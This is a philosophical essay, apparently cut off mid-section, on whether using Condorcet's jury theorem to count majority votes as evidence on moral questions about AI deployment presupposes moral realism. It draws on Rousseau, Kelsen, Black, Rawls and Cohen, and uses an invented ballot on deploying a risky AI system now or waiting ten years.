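# Does majority voting on the moral side of AI tradeoffs presuppose moral realism?

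## What a jury theorem assumes and what moral realism claims

A jury theorem is a mathematical result about how likely a majority is to pick the correct one of two options. The French mathematician and philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet published the first one in 1785. Under his conditions, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be correct, even if each voter is only slightly more reliable than a coin flip. The theorem is named after juries, but political philosophers now use it mostly in arguments about democracy. They argue that if citizens are even modestly good at judging public questions, a large vote is a good way to find the right answer as well as a fair way to settle the matter.

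The argument works only where there is a right answer to find. There is one when a jury decides whether a defendant committed a crime. Some decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) are less clear because they are partly moral. How likely a system is to cause a disaster is a factual question, but whether large benefits for people now alive justify that chance is a moral one. Philosophers disagree over whether moral questions have true answers and, if so, what makes them true. Moral realists hold that some moral judgements are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. If jury theorems needed that assumption, anyone who cited a large majority as evidence on the moral side of an AI decision would be relying on moral realism, knowingly or not.

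### The theorem and its conditions

Take a group of n voters, with n odd to rule out ties, who choose between two options by simple majority. Exactly one option is correct. Each voter's competence, p, is the probability that the voter picks it. The smallest majority, m, is (n + 1)/2. The probability that the majority is correct is then

Pₙ = Σ C(n, h) · pʰ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ, summed over every h from m to n.

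Here h is the number of correct votes, and C(n, h) is the number of ways to choose h voters out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly h voters are right, and the sum covers every h that is a majority of n.

Siscoe (2022), in *Condorcet's Jury Theorem and Democracy*, works through the case of three voters with competence 0.6. The majority is right if all three voters are right or if exactly two are. The probability that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. There are three ways for exactly two to be right, each with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144. The total is 0.648, a little better than one voter alone. With 25 such voters, it is 0.846. Large groups can be reliable even with less competent voters. At a competence of 0.55, a majority of 101 voters is right with probability about 0.84, and a majority of 1,001 with probability about 0.999. This follows from the law of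 large numbers, because as the group grows, the share of correct votes settles near 55%, which is a majority.

The same arithmetic works against voters whose competence is below one half. If competence is 0.45, the share of correct votes settles near 45%, and the probability that the majority is right is only about 0.16 with 101 voters and about 0.001 with 1,001. Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989), in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, state that as the number of voters grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 1 if competence is above one half, approaches 0 if it is below, and stays the same if it is exactly one half. The result for competence below one half is the reverse jury theorem. Whether a big majority is strong evidence for or against the winning option therefore depends on whether the voters' competence is above or below one half.

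The result for large groups does not require voters to be equally competent. Owen and colleagues prove that the majority's accuracy approaches 1 as the group grows if average competence is above one half. In small groups, average competence can be a poor guide to the majority's accuracy. Three voters with competences of 0.72, 0.72 and 0 average 0.48, yet their majority is right with probability 0.518.

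Independence is harder to satisfy. It requires that, once we know which option is correct, one person's vote gives no further clue to anyone else's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot does not guarantee this, because voters who never meet may still have read the same misleading report, and such common causes make them err together. We can restore independence by holding the common causes fixed in the calculation, but then the competence condition fails, since nobody is reliable in cases where the shared evidence misleads. A later version of the theorem requires only that voters be competent more often than not across the cases they might face. Larger groups then still do at least as well as smaller ones, but the probability of a correct majority levels off below 1. If the arguments in circulation point the right way in 70% of cases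 and mislead in the other 30%, that probability cannot exceed 0.7, whatever the size of the electorate.

Voters must also be sincere, meaning that they vote for the option they judge correct. Self-interest can lead them to vote otherwise, but so can strategic reasoning, even when they all want the correct result. For example, a juror on a panel of nine might believe the defendant is guilty but reason that her vote matters only if the other eight split four to four. Such a split among competent colleagues is some evidence of innocence, so she votes to acquit. If all nine jurors believe the defendant is guilty but reason this way, they acquit. This problem is probably small in a large electorate, because the chance of casting the deciding vote is so slight that even a weak wish to vote honestly outweighs the strategic incentive.

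All the figures so far give the chance that the majority favours an option, given that the option is correct. After a vote, people want to know the converse, the chance that the winning option is correct given that it won. List (2002), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, shows that this depends on how probable the option seemed beforehand. If r is that prior probability and d is the winning margin in votes, the answer is

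r · pᵈ / [r · pᵈ + (1 − r) · (1 − p)ᵈ].

Suppose 101 voters with competence 0.55 split 56 to 45, a margin of 11. An observer who thought the two options equally likely to be correct before the vote should now give the winner a probability of about 0.90, while one who had given it a probability of 0.10 should now give it about 0.50. For a given competence, only the margin affects this update, not the size of the electorate, so a vote of 507 to 493 is stronger evidence than a vote of 12 to 0. The prior matters a good deal on moral questions, where people have firm and opposed convictions, and the theorem provides no way to choose it.

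### The example ballot

Suppose voters must decide when to deploy a powerful new AI system. Option A is to deploy it now, which would greatly improve the income and health of people alive today but carries a 2% chance of human extinction. Option B is to wait ten years, which would mean forgoing those gains in the meantime but would lower the chance of extinction to 0.5%. The figures are invented, and every voter accepts them. They disagree only about how to weigh ten years of lost benefits, including the benefits that people who die during the wait will never receive, against a difference of 1.5 percentage points in the chance of extinction.

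Whether a vote can be mistaken depends on how the question is worded. Dietrich and Spiekermann's handbook chapter *Jury Theorems* illustrates this with the British referendum of 2016. Asking voters whether they "prefer" to stay in the European Union would invite them to report a preference, while asking whether membership is "better for the UK" would invite a judgement that could be mistaken. The actual question was whether the country "should" remain, and whether that has a correct answer depends partly on one's view of morality. The example ballot asks which option is morally right, and a vote for B counts as the judgement "Option A is wrong".

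In the standard version of the theorem, a voter is competent on this ballot only if they are more likely than not to choose A if A is right, and more likely than not to choose B if B is right. Someone who votes for delay whenever extinction comes up doesn't meet this standard, however well informed they are, because they are certain to be wrong if delay is the wrong choice. Agreement on the figures doesn't make such a voter competent. It only ensures that any error a voter makes is a moral one.

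### What "Option A is wrong" could mean

Cognitivists hold that moral judgements are beliefs, which can be true or false. On their view, a voter who judges that option A is morally wrong has a belief about A, just as a voter who thinks A carries a 2% chance of extinction does.

Moral realists are cognitivists who add that some moral judgements are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. If option A is wrong, it would still be wrong if every voter approved of it. Definitions vary on whether realism requires this independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) treats as common ground only that moral claims purport to report facts and that some are true, and notes that some accounts add independence. The same encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* distinguishes minimal realism, which doesn't require independence, from robust realism, which does. "Moral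 realism" here means the robust kind, because nobody doubts that jury theorems need something like the minimal kind, and the dispute is over whether they also need independence.

Realists take wrongness to be independent of minds in the sense that people's attitudes to option A, or their opinions about whether it is wrong, do not by themselves settle whether it is. Its wrongness may well depend on minds in another sense, since it may depend on how much suffering or enjoyment the option would cause. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the happiness they produce, can therefore be a realist.

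Constructivists hold that what people would agree to under specified conditions fixes the moral truths. On this view, Option A might be wrong because people who did not know which generation they belonged to would agree to forbid gambles of that kind. Conventionalists hold that the prevailing values of an actual community fix the moral truths for that community. Option A is then wrong if those values condemn taking such a risk for such gains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on anti-realism illustrates this kind of dependence with the price of a diamond. A diamond is worth $1,000 only because of what people think, yet a single buyer can know its price or get it wrong.

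Expressivists think a voter who calls option A wrong is expressing an attitude against it, or a plan to avoid it, rather than describing it. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer gave a blunt version of this view in 1936, when he argued that "Stealing money is wrong" amounts to "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. On this view, two voters who disagree about option A have clashing attitudes, and neither has misreported a moral fact. Later expressivists have tried to justify calling moral judgements true, which complicates the picture considerably.

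Error theorists agree with cognitivists that moral judgements are attempts to state truths, but think that all of them fail. Their view of morality is roughly like an atheist's view of religion. Someone who says "God loves you" is making a claim about the world, and an atheist thinks the claim is untrue because there is no God. Similarly, an error theorist thinks "Option A is wrong" is untrue because nothing has the property of being morally wrong.

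### Four requirements that people run together

"The theorem needs a right answer" can mean at least four things. The first is truth-aptness: the question has answers that can be true or false. The second is that one of the two options is correct, and the same one for all voters. The third is that there is a procedure-independent standard, a test of correctness that does not depend on how the vote comes out. The fourth and strongest is independence from attitudes, so that the correct option would be correct whatever anybody thought or wanted. The views just described meet different combinations of these requirements.

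| View | True or false answers | One option correct | Correct before the vote | Correct whatever anyone's attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | Yes | Yes, barring a tie | Yes | Yes |
| Constructivism | Yes | Yes, if the agreement covers the case | Yes, if the agreement does not include this vote | No |
| Conventionalism | Yes | Yes, if prevailing values cover the case | Yes, if those values predate the vote | No |
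| Expressivism (early versions) | No | No | Does not arise | Does not arise |
| Error theory | Yes | No | Does not arise | Does not arise |

Error theory is the reason to distinguish whether moral claims are truth-apt from whether there is a correct option. Cognitivists could be right that voters hold beliefs about option A, argue for them, and change their minds when they meet a better argument. But if the error theorist is right, "Option A is morally right" and "Option B is morally right" are both untrue. Then there is no correct vote, so it makes no sense to say that a voter has a 0.55 chance of casting it.

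If we reword the question as "Is option A wrong, yes or no?", the error theorist will grant that "no" is the true answer, but an electorate that reliably found such answers would still not know which option to take. The answer is true only in the way that "my dog is not a unicorn" is true, because on this view nothing is wrong, including option B. As the anti-realism entry stresses, an error theorist who denies that an act is wrong does not mean that it is permissible.

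The formula counts correct votes, so of the four requirements, it needs a question on which votes can be correct or mistaken, and an option that is correct. It also needs the correct option not to depend on the votes. If the right option were by definition whichever one won, each voter would be correct exactly when enough others voted the same way. The voters' chances of being correct could then not be independent, and the multiplication behind the formula would be invalid. The majority would also be right whatever its size, so its size would not be evidence of anything.

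The calculation doesn't assume that the correct answer is independent of people's attitudes. If 101 voters each have competence 0.55 about what people would agree to under fair conditions, their majority is right about it with probability 0.84, and the same holds for a realist's moral facts. Owen and colleagues point out that one can even drop correctness and read p as a voter's chance of picking a given option. The mathematics still holds, but it then describes how majorities form out of unpredictable preferences. Any connection with truth comes from what we take "correct" to mean.

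The encyclopedia article *Moral Realism* divides realism into a semantic thesis that moral statements purport to represent facts, an alethic thesis that some of them are true, and a metaphysical thesis about what their truth consists in. None of these concerns the timing of a vote. Realism does provide a procedure-independent standard, because if no attitude can change a moral truth, no vote can either. But it claims far more than the theorem requires, and a weaker view can also provide that standard.

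Theorists of voting have mostly come to accept that jury theorems do not presuppose moral realism, though their wording is not always consistent. In their handbook chapter, Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of an objectively correct option the main metaphysical assumption of jury theorems, and they explain "correct" in a "voter-independent sense", which sounds like realism. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on jury theorems, they ask only that correctness not depend on who takes part, how they deliberate, or how the votes are added up. They write that a standard constructivists would recognise is enough, as long as it is constructed before the decision. The two texts are compatible if "objective" in the chapter means only that the answer is the same for every voter and does not depend on the result. Dietrich and Spiekermann allow for this in the chapter when they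 consider that the objective fact might be a fact about what most people prefer. Williams (2025), in *Does this democracy work?*, also denies that a procedure-independent standard assumes moral realism, and cites Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann, who count realism as one of several views that could supply such a standard.

So the formula does not presuppose moral realism, but someone who uses it might, because the formula assumes that voters are competent and someone still has to explain why they should have more than an even chance of being right about option A. Williams describes this difficulty as a circle. To know that a vote reached the correct decision, we need to know that the voters were reliable, and to check their reliability, we need to know which decisions were correct. One familiar defence of competence is that people who are regularly wrong could reverse their judgements, but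 they would first have to find out that they were wrong, which brings back the circle.

How easily voters can avoid shared error depends on what makes moral claims true. If prevailing values settle whether option A is wrong, then voters who grew up with those values have had some chance to learn them. If the truth is independent of all attitudes, then the whole electorate could be mistaken, and realists need to explain how voters come to track it. Critics of realism argue that natural selection shaped our moral faculties to help us cooperate and survive, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if those faculties also led us to independent moral truths. Some realists reply that cooperation may itself be part of what is independently valuable. This debate suggests that realism makes the theorem's assumption of voter competence harder to defend, so it would be odd if the theorem presupposed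 realism.

People could also end up assuming realism because of what they want the result to prove. A conventionalist can take a large majority for option B as good evidence that the community's values condemn option A. Some campaigners for B will also want to claim that risking extinction for those gains would be wrong even in a community whose values welcomed the gamble. To support that claim with the vote, they need a moral truth that does not depend on the community's values and a reason to think that its members can recognise that truth.

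## Voting as judgement or as will, from Rousseau to Black (1762 to 1958)

A jury theorem can apply to the example ballot only if voters are trying to answer a question. If a vote for option B means only that the voter wants to wait, it can't be mistaken, and the count shows only how many people want to wait. Political thinkers have argued since the eighteenth century over whether voters are answering a question or stating what they want. They have often confused that dispute with another, over whether political questions have true answers.

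### What Rousseau and Condorcet took voters to be judging

The Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau gave the best-known early statement of the view that votes are judgements. In *Voting*, the second chapter of book IV of *The Social Contract* (1762), he considers an assembly voting on a new law. He writes that the people are asked whether the law conforms to the general will, not exactly whether they approve of it. The general will is the will they share as citizens, which aims at the common good. Each vote states an opinion on whether the law conforms to it. If the other side wins, this proves "neither more nor less than that I was mistaken".

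Rousseau wanted people to live under laws while still obeying only themselves, but outvoted citizens seem to be obeying the majority. He argued that they wanted the general will to prevail and were wrong about what it was, so they did not really want what they voted for. This holds only if the majority still has the qualities of the general will. Where it has lost them, he thought, nobody can be free, whichever side they take.

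So Rousseau's voters can be wrong about the general will, but the general will is not a moral fact of the realist's kind, because it is a human will. Rousseau did believe in a higher justice, but the assembly does not vote on it. He says elsewhere in *The Social Contract* that all justice comes from God, but that people would need no laws if they knew how to receive it directly.

It is harder to say whether, for Rousseau, counting votes detects the general will or creates it. His statement that the general will "is found by counting votes" fits either reading. Earlier in the same chapter, however, he says that the rules for counting votes should depend partly on how easy the general will is to discover (G. D. H. Cole's translation, Standard Ebooks). This favours detection, because the advice would make little sense if the general will came into existence only with the result. If counting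 votes does detect the general will, Rousseau had a procedure-independent standard without moral realism.

In 1785, Condorcet argued that voters judge whether a proposition is true, for instance that an accused person is guilty, that a law is just, or that one candidate is better than another. He thought a state may fairly make people obey a law they opposed only if the decision is very probably correct. He also believed that people have rights because they can feel and reason, and that no majority can cancel those rights. This belief puts him nearer to moral realism than Rousseau, but his calculation of how likely a majority is to be correct doesn't depend on it, and would work equally well for votes on what Rousseau's general will is.

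Rousseau's conclusion that the losing voters were mistaken is stronger than Condorcet's mathematics supports. Suppose 1,001 voters with competence 0.55 pass a law by a single vote, and the two sides seemed equally likely to be right beforehand. By the formula for a winning margin, the probability that the majority is right is 0.55, so the result is only weak evidence that the losers were mistaken.

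In *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges*, Schwartzberg (2015) calls Rousseau the patron saint of epistemic democrats, who value democracy because its decisions tend to be correct. She dates the habit of interpreting Rousseau through Condorcet to the 1980s, when Joshua Cohen revived the epistemic view and Grofman and Feld used Condorcet's jury theorem to explain the general will. She also warns that epistemic democrats could be accused of cherry-picking, since almost every text they cite has another reasonable interpretation.

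### Kelsen's case for relativism

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen thought the judgement view was dangerous. He defended democracy in *Vom Wesen und Wert der Demokratie* ("On the Essence and Value of Democracy", 1920, enlarged in 1929) and in a long 1955 essay, "Foundations of Democracy". In *Kelsen on Democracy and Majority Decision*, Lagerspetz reconstructs Kelsen's argument as a response to a case for rule by experts that goes back to Plato. According to that case, political decisions should promote the common good, and people can know what that good is, though some know more about it than others. Those who know most are most likely to promote it, so they should decide, just as a captain commands a ship.

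Epistemic democrats answer that voting is the best source of this knowledge. Kelsen denied that such knowledge exists. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Facts alone never establish what ought to be done. Every such conclusion rests on a further premise about what ought to be, and the chain ends in a premise that nobody has justified.
2. Judgements about the common good are therefore subjective, and people's judgements may differ fundamentally.
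3. No one of these judgements has a rational claim to privilege over the rest.
4. The state must make decisions all the same.
5. Majority rule treats every option and every group of voters equally, and it always produces a decision unless there is a tie.
6. A relativist should therefore favour majority rule.

Kelsen added that belief in absolute values favours autocracy. Sferrazza Papa (2023), in *Compromised Truth*, quotes his remark that assuming people can know absolute truths and values puts democracy in a "hopeless situation". If somebody knows what is right, it is hard to see why other people's opinions should count against it. Kelsen therefore paired relativism with democracy and "philosophical absolutism" with autocracy. He meant this as a logical correspondence and accepted that people's politics often don't match their philosophy.

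Kelsen thought he saw the same authoritarian tendency in Rousseau. He argued that if a vote is the best evidence of the common good, the losers have a conclusive reason to change their minds, and continued opposition becomes unreasonable. Yet democracies depend on people who accept a result and keep arguing against it. This is a fair objection to Rousseau's wording, but it doesn't apply to Condorcet, because the best available evidence can still be weak. In the vote of 56 to 45 described earlier, someone who had given the winning option a 10% chance of being correct should afterwards give it about 50%. They can accept the count as evidence and still reasonably want another vote.

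Kelsen's best-known illustration comes from the Gospel of John. Jesus tells Pontius Pilate, the Roman governor, that he came into the world to bear witness to the truth, and Pilate asks, "What is truth?" In his 1920 commentary, quoted in the German-language chapter *Pontius Pilatus*, Kelsen says that Pilate holds a vote because he does not know what truth is and, as a Roman, is used to thinking democratically. The crowd chooses to free Barabbas, a robber, instead of Jesus. Kelsen foresaw that believers would say the example counts against democracy. He accepted their objection only if they were as certain of their political truth, which they might have to impose by bloodshed, as the Son of God was of his.

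That condition is too strict. A person can have good reason to think a crowd is wrong without being certain of it, and Pilate had just announced that he found no guilt in the prisoner. A trial is also an odd example, because a relativist about values can admit that the question of guilt has a right answer.

Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, complained that the death of an innocent man did not seem to worry Kelsen. In *The Democrat-Skeptic Reads Cardinal Ratzinger*, Michnik (2007) replied that no sceptical democrat wants a hateful mob to pass sentence in place of an independent court, and that it was not sceptics who burned Jan Hus or Giordano Bruno. This reply defends sceptical democrats well, but it gives up Kelsen's example of Pilate, because Michnik denies that Pilate was acting as a democrat.

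### Whether relativism supports majority rule

Lagerspetz finds four different views in what Kelsen called "relativism": that moral judgements only express emotions or interests, that all judgements rest on presuppositions nobody can justify, that all judgements are open to revision, and that the mind helps shape what it knows. Only the first view conflicts with the case for rule by experts. Patients have reason to defer to a doctor even though the doctor's knowledge is fallible and rests on assumptions. Citizens could likewise have reason to defer to someone with fallible knowledge of the common good.

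But if moral judgements only express emotions, so does the judgement that the state should treat everyone's convictions equally. Kelsen needs that judgement to conclude that a relativist should favour majority rule because it treats everyone's convictions equally. He can't derive the judgement from relativism, because relativism is a theory about the status of values and he insisted that no "ought" follows from an "is".

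Gibbs (2024) makes a similar objection in *The Foundations of Constitutional Democracy*. Kelsen thought relativism leads people to recognise different convictions as equally valid, but without objective moral criteria it is unclear what could make them equal. Carlo Accetti, a political scientist sympathetic to Kelsen, has tried to keep relativism from refuting itself by treating it as a theory about moral judgements rather than as a moral judgement. Gibbs replies that the problem returns once Kelsen uses the theory to recommend democracy, because he is then either claiming a validity for his recommendation that relativism denies to all others or expressing a personal preference.

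At most, relativism removes one objection to majority rule, by denying that anyone has the moral knowledge that would entitle them to govern. It gives no reason to prefer a majority to a dictator, and someone who wants a dictator can be as thorough a relativist as Kelsen was.

Kelsen's positive argument for majority rule rests on freedom. He counted people as politically free to the extent that the law matches what they want. A unanimity rule lets one person block a change that everyone else wants. If a change in the law needs three-quarters of the votes, nearly three-quarters of the people can want it and still not get it. Under simple majority rule, the people who don't get their way never outnumber those who do.

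Lagerspetz connects this argument with a result that the political scientist Douglas Rae published in 1969. Five people who each vote yes or no can produce 32 patterns of votes. If all are equally likely, any one voter gets the outcome they want in 22 of them under simple majority rule, in 20 if a proposal needs four votes, and in 17 if it needs all five. The calculation doesn't apply when a minority loses every time, because the patterns are then not equally likely. Lagerspetz regards permanent minorities as a serious problem for Kelsen.

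This argument works whether or not the question on the ballot has a true answer, but it does assume that freedom matters, and matters equally for everyone. Relativists and moral realists can both hold those values.

The realists in the dispute were defenders of natural law, the doctrine that some moral standards hold for all human beings and bind every lawmaker. As Gibbs recounts, the Protestant theologians Emil Brunner and Reinhold Niebuhr reversed Kelsen's charge by holding relativism and legal positivism partly responsible for totalitarianism, since a state that recognises no justice above the law can treat whatever its rulers will as law. The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain thought that democracy had grown out of a better understanding of natural law, which he credited to Christianity.

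Kelsen answered that Brunner and Niebuhr were relativists in disguise. He pointed out that Brunner separated an unchanging heavenly justice from a worldly justice that varies with historical conditions, and that Niebuhr allowed that democracies must keep revising their principles of justice. Gibbs thinks this reply fails, because the natural-law tradition had always held that lawmakers must adapt general standards to local conditions. The French philosopher Yves Simon made that task central to his theory of democracy. He argued that a community often has several acceptable ways to pursue the common good and needs an authority to choose one so that people can act together. Elections let the community appoint and dismiss that authority.

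Simon's theory shows that someone can believe in absolute values without favouring autocracy. It also shows that jury theorems may have no use even if moral realism is true. Suppose that deploying the AI system after eight years or after twelve would meet every moral requirement. A vote between the two would then have no correct answer, even for a realist, and a majority for twelve years would only settle which to adopt.

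### No test and no truth

In *The Theory of Committees and Elections* (1958), the Scottish economist Duncan Black rejected the use of Condorcet's theorem for elections. He had helped to revive interest in Condorcet for a different discovery, that majorities can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Black allowed that the probability theory might suit juries, because we can at least conceive of a test that would show whether a judge's guilty verdict was correct. He wrote that no such test is conceivable for elections, so the probability that a voter's opinion is correct has no definite meaning.

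Black infers that a claim lacks meaning because there is no test for it. This inference would be valid under the principle, held by logical positivists such as A. J. Ayer, that a statement has factual meaning only if some possible observation would count for or against it. Most philosophers have since abandoned that principle, partly because it seems to fail its own test. Without it, Black's conclusion doesn't follow. A moral realist can grant that no observation would show whether option A is wrong and still hold that it either is or isn't.

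Black's claim that no test is conceivable is also open to question. For a conventionalist, the question is whether the community's prevailing values condemn option A, and a careful survey of those values could check the result of a vote. Whether Black is right therefore depends partly on what makes moral claims true, which his objection leaves open.

The two problems also affect the mathematics differently. Competence is undefined if there is no truth about option A, so the theorem doesn't apply. If there is a truth but no test for it, competence has a value that nobody can measure directly. A vote of 600 to 400 for option B would then be overwhelming evidence for B if competence is 0.55, equally strong evidence against B if it is 0.45, and no evidence if it is 0.5. In both cases, someone who wants to cite the majority can't yet show that the vote is evidence, but only if there is a truth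 could they look for indirect reasons to trust the voters.

Schwartzberg notices this distinction, writing that there may be no independent standard of correct decisions, or there may be one but we might have no way of knowing whether we had met it. Her own objection to epistemic democracy includes the stronger claim that democracies deal largely with questions that are not plausibly "truth-apt". She uses the term loosely, to mean that a question has a right answer. In the stricter usage, even an error theorist can call moral questions truth-apt.

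She mostly treats the claim as obvious and writes at greater length about disagreement. Reasonable citizens disagree about what justice requires, and even the economists whose consensus supposedly exposes voters' errors disagree about how to weigh the values involved. Disagreement makes it hard to tell who is right, but it doesn't show that nobody is. Her remark about prediction is a bigger problem for the example ballot. She doubts that some models of collective wisdom, which explain how groups make good forecasts, help much if democratic decisions are mostly arguments about ends. Voters on the example ballot already agree on the forecasts, so they have only ends left to argue about.

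In what Schwartzberg calls "judgment democracy", citizens vote on their considered judgements rather than mere wants. These judgements may concern their own interests or the common good, and in her view majority rule is legitimate because it respects everyone equally as a judge. She keeps Rousseau's idea that voters express judgements but drops his inference that those who are outvoted were wrong.

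### Votes as wants

Horn (2025), in *Before and After Epistemic Democracy*, defends the older view that a vote expresses what the voter wants and that an election adds those wants together. He accepts jury theorems as mathematics but objects that they concern a question voters were never asked. Voters are asked, in effect, which option they would prefer, not which candidate is likely to produce the greatest total well-being over the next four years. Horn thinks that if they were asked the second question, many would quietly answer the first instead.

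On this view, votes and election results can still be correct in a modest sense. A vote is correct if it accurately reflects the voter's attitude to the options at the time, and a result is correct if a fair procedure produced it and the tally is accurate. Neither kind of correctness depends on whether the winning option is good for anyone. Horn accepts that a cruel electorate may therefore govern itself democratically and make its country an unpleasant place to live.

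David Estlund, a leading epistemic democrat, has objected that if fairness is all that matters, a coin flip should do as well as a vote, since it also gives everyone equal weight. Horn answers convincingly that self-government requires policy to respond to what citizens want, which a coin flip doesn't do.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore raises a harder problem when she asks why politicians bother with campaigns, arguments and information if no option is really better than another. She mentions a proposed European constitution, some 300 pages long, that was mailed to citizens who were about to vote on it. Horn replies that campaigners can give voters reasons to think they would enjoy one state of affairs more than another, and that these reasons could fill 300 pages. This explains much ordinary campaigning, but it fits the example ballot poorly. Someone arguing for option B might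 say that present patients have no right to gamble with everyone's future. That argument isn't about what voters would enjoy, and it may be aimed at a patient who knows that option A would benefit them greatly.

Landemore's point is therefore good evidence that people often treat political questions as having better and worse answers, but it can't show that they are right to, because an error theorist would expect the same campaigns and think the campaigners all mistaken.

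Horn's central claim likewise leaves open whether moral realism is true. He notes that Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann defend applying jury theorems to value judgements by arguing that such judgements may be true or false. He answers that people's wants are usually not estimates of anything, moral or otherwise. If he is right, a realist and an error theorist should both read an ordinary election result as a record of what people wanted.

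### What a 60% majority could claim

Suppose again that 600 of 1,000 voters choose option B. If their votes express wants, supporters of B can say that more people want to wait than want to deploy the system now. Following Kelsen, they can add that waiting leaves 400 people under a decision they oppose, while deployment would leave 600. They can also say that the procedure gave everyone equal weight. These are serious reasons to adopt B, particularly if the dispute is only a clash of preferences, which David Enoch has argued should be resolved impartially.

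If votes express wants, the result can't support the claim that waiting is probably right. If the prior odds were even and each voter independently had a 55% chance of being right, a jury theorem would put the odds in favour of option B at more than a hundred million billion to one, but on this view that figure has no meaning. A 90% majority would be no better as moral evidence than a 51% majority, and would differ only in leaving fewer people dissatisfied.

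Even the claim about wants depends on what the ballot asks. The example ballot asks which option is morally right, and a sick voter might sincerely answer B (delay) while badly wanting A (deployment). If enough voters are like that, 60% could vote for delay when most people want deployment. A ballot meant to count wants should ask voters what they want. That count would still leave out people who have no vote, including future generations whose existence depends on the decision, except so far as present voters care about them. Voters making a judgement can take those people into account whatever they want for themselves.

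## Standards built from agreement: Rawls, Cohen, Nino and Estlund (1971 to 2008)

For a constructivist, votes can be right or wrong about what people would accept under stated conditions, such as being impartial and well informed. No real electorate meets such conditions, so a real vote can't settle what people would accept under them, though it might be good evidence. To apply a jury theorem to the example ballot, a constructivist has to specify the conditions and explain why a real voter would be more likely than not to pick the option that people would accept under them.

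### Rawls on what a vote estimates

The best-known set of conditions comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971). Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides their class, wealth and natural abilities from them so that nobody can tailor the principles to suit themselves. For Rawls, the principles they would choose are the principles of justice. He presents the choice as purely hypothetical.

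In section 54, on majority rule, Rawls rejects the view that whatever the majority wills is right. He extends the thought experiment to imaginary legislators who know general facts about their society and conscientiously try to follow the principles of justice, and he counts as just the laws they would enact. Even these legislators would have to vote, because the facts are often ambiguous and rational people read them differently. Rawls calls the result of the vote an "estimate" of what best fits the conception of justice, and he accepts that even the ideal legislature can be mistaken. His standard is therefore independent of the voting procedure, but it depends on what people would agree to rather than on any realist moral fact.

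He considered applying Condorcet's theorem to these legislators but decided against it. We would have to be sure that a typical legislator is more likely to be right than wrong, and their votes would not be independent, because each would have heard the others' arguments. He ruled out independence too quickly. Estlund observes in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* that influence between voters doesn't automatically destroy independence, though nobody knows exactly how much influence the theorem can tolerate. Legislators who hear the same debate and then weigh it separately might still make independent errors, unless the debate itself misleads them.

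Rawls expected discussion to improve decisions, because no legislator knows everything the others know or can draw every inference they can draw together. But he thought legislators have to aim at justice. Buyers and sellers in an ideal market can produce an efficient result without aiming at efficiency, but Rawls knew of no voting system that produces justice without voters aiming at it. He also gave no extra weight to voters who feel strongly, because confident people are not more likely to be right. He thought citizens should normally obey the result but need not believe it is just.

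Rawls's principles of justice sometimes do not determine a single answer. In his example of the rate of savings, meaning how much each generation should set aside for later ones, they rule out only the extremes. If a law falls within the range that conscientious legislators could reasonably favour, the majority's decision settles the matter in practice without defining what is right. Rawls called this quasi-pure procedural justice.

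The example ballot resembles the savings problem because it also asks people now alive to give something up for later generations. If both options fall within the permitted range, the ballot has no correct answer, as in Simon's case of several acceptable policies. A majority for waiting is then a reason to wait, but not evidence that deployment would be wrong.

### Cohen's three conditions

Joshua Cohen gave the epistemic view of voting its standard form in a 1986 paper, "An Epistemic Conception of Democracy". He was answering the political scientist William Riker, who had argued that no vote reveals a will of the people, because different voting rules can turn the same opinions into different results. According to Schwartzberg, Cohen allowed that Riker might be right about a purely procedural account, on which the general will is whatever the procedure produces. On that account, if three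 voting rules pick three different winners, there are three general wills. But if the general will exists independently of the vote, the three results are conflicting evidence about what it is.

Cohen's conception has three parts. First, a standard of correct decisions exists independently of current opinion and voting results. Second, votes express beliefs about which policy meets that standard. Third, people adjust those beliefs partly in response to what others believe, which is also evidence. Williams states the third part more broadly, as the assumption that some democratic mechanism will discover which decisions are correct.

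Both realists and constructivists could accept all three parts. But the third is hard to reconcile with Condorcet's jury theorem, because the more voters adjust to one another before they vote, the less each vote adds to the evidence. In the extreme case, a thousand people who have all adopted one person's opinion are no more reliable than that person.

In a later essay Cohen offered a constructivist standard, under which a decision is legitimate if free and equal people would agree to it after reasoned discussion. He also wrote that deliberation determines what is good, and that nothing determines it beforehand. If he meant actual deliberation, people's conclusions from it could never be mistaken.

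### When a vote makes its own result correct

If "correct" simply meant "chosen by this vote", the majority would be correct with probability 1 and would have discovered nothing. Condorcet's formula does not describe such a case. Suppose 101 voters each toss a fair coin to choose between options A and B. Each has a 0.54 chance of being on the winning side, and therefore of being "correct". This is slightly above one half because a voter's own vote helps decide which side wins. With a competence of 0.54, the formula, which assumes that voters are correct independently of one another, gives the majority a 0.79 chance of being correct, although by definition the chance is 1.

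Williams compares this to declaring a thermometer accurate by definition. The temperature is then whatever the thermometer reads, and no better instrument could show that the reading was wrong.

To avoid circularity, the standard has to be independent of the vote we are assessing, though it need not be independent of every conceivable vote or discussion. Estlund says this explicitly when he defines a procedure-independent standard, and he accordingly reads Cohen as holding that ideal deliberation determines what is good and that actual deliberation can fall short of the ideal. On that reading Cohen avoids the circularity. Rawls avoids it too, because no real vote can change what people would choose behind the veil of ignorance. Conventionalists avoid it if the values they appeal to were in place before the vote. A constructivist who thinks the community's actual decision creates the moral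 truth does not avoid it, even if a long and fair debate came first.

A vote can also change what people ought to do by changing the facts. If a majority chooses to wait and most companies comply, deploying the system anyway may become unfair to those companies. That unfairness would be a new reason to wait, but it wouldn't show that the majority was right to choose waiting.

### Nino on discussion as evidence

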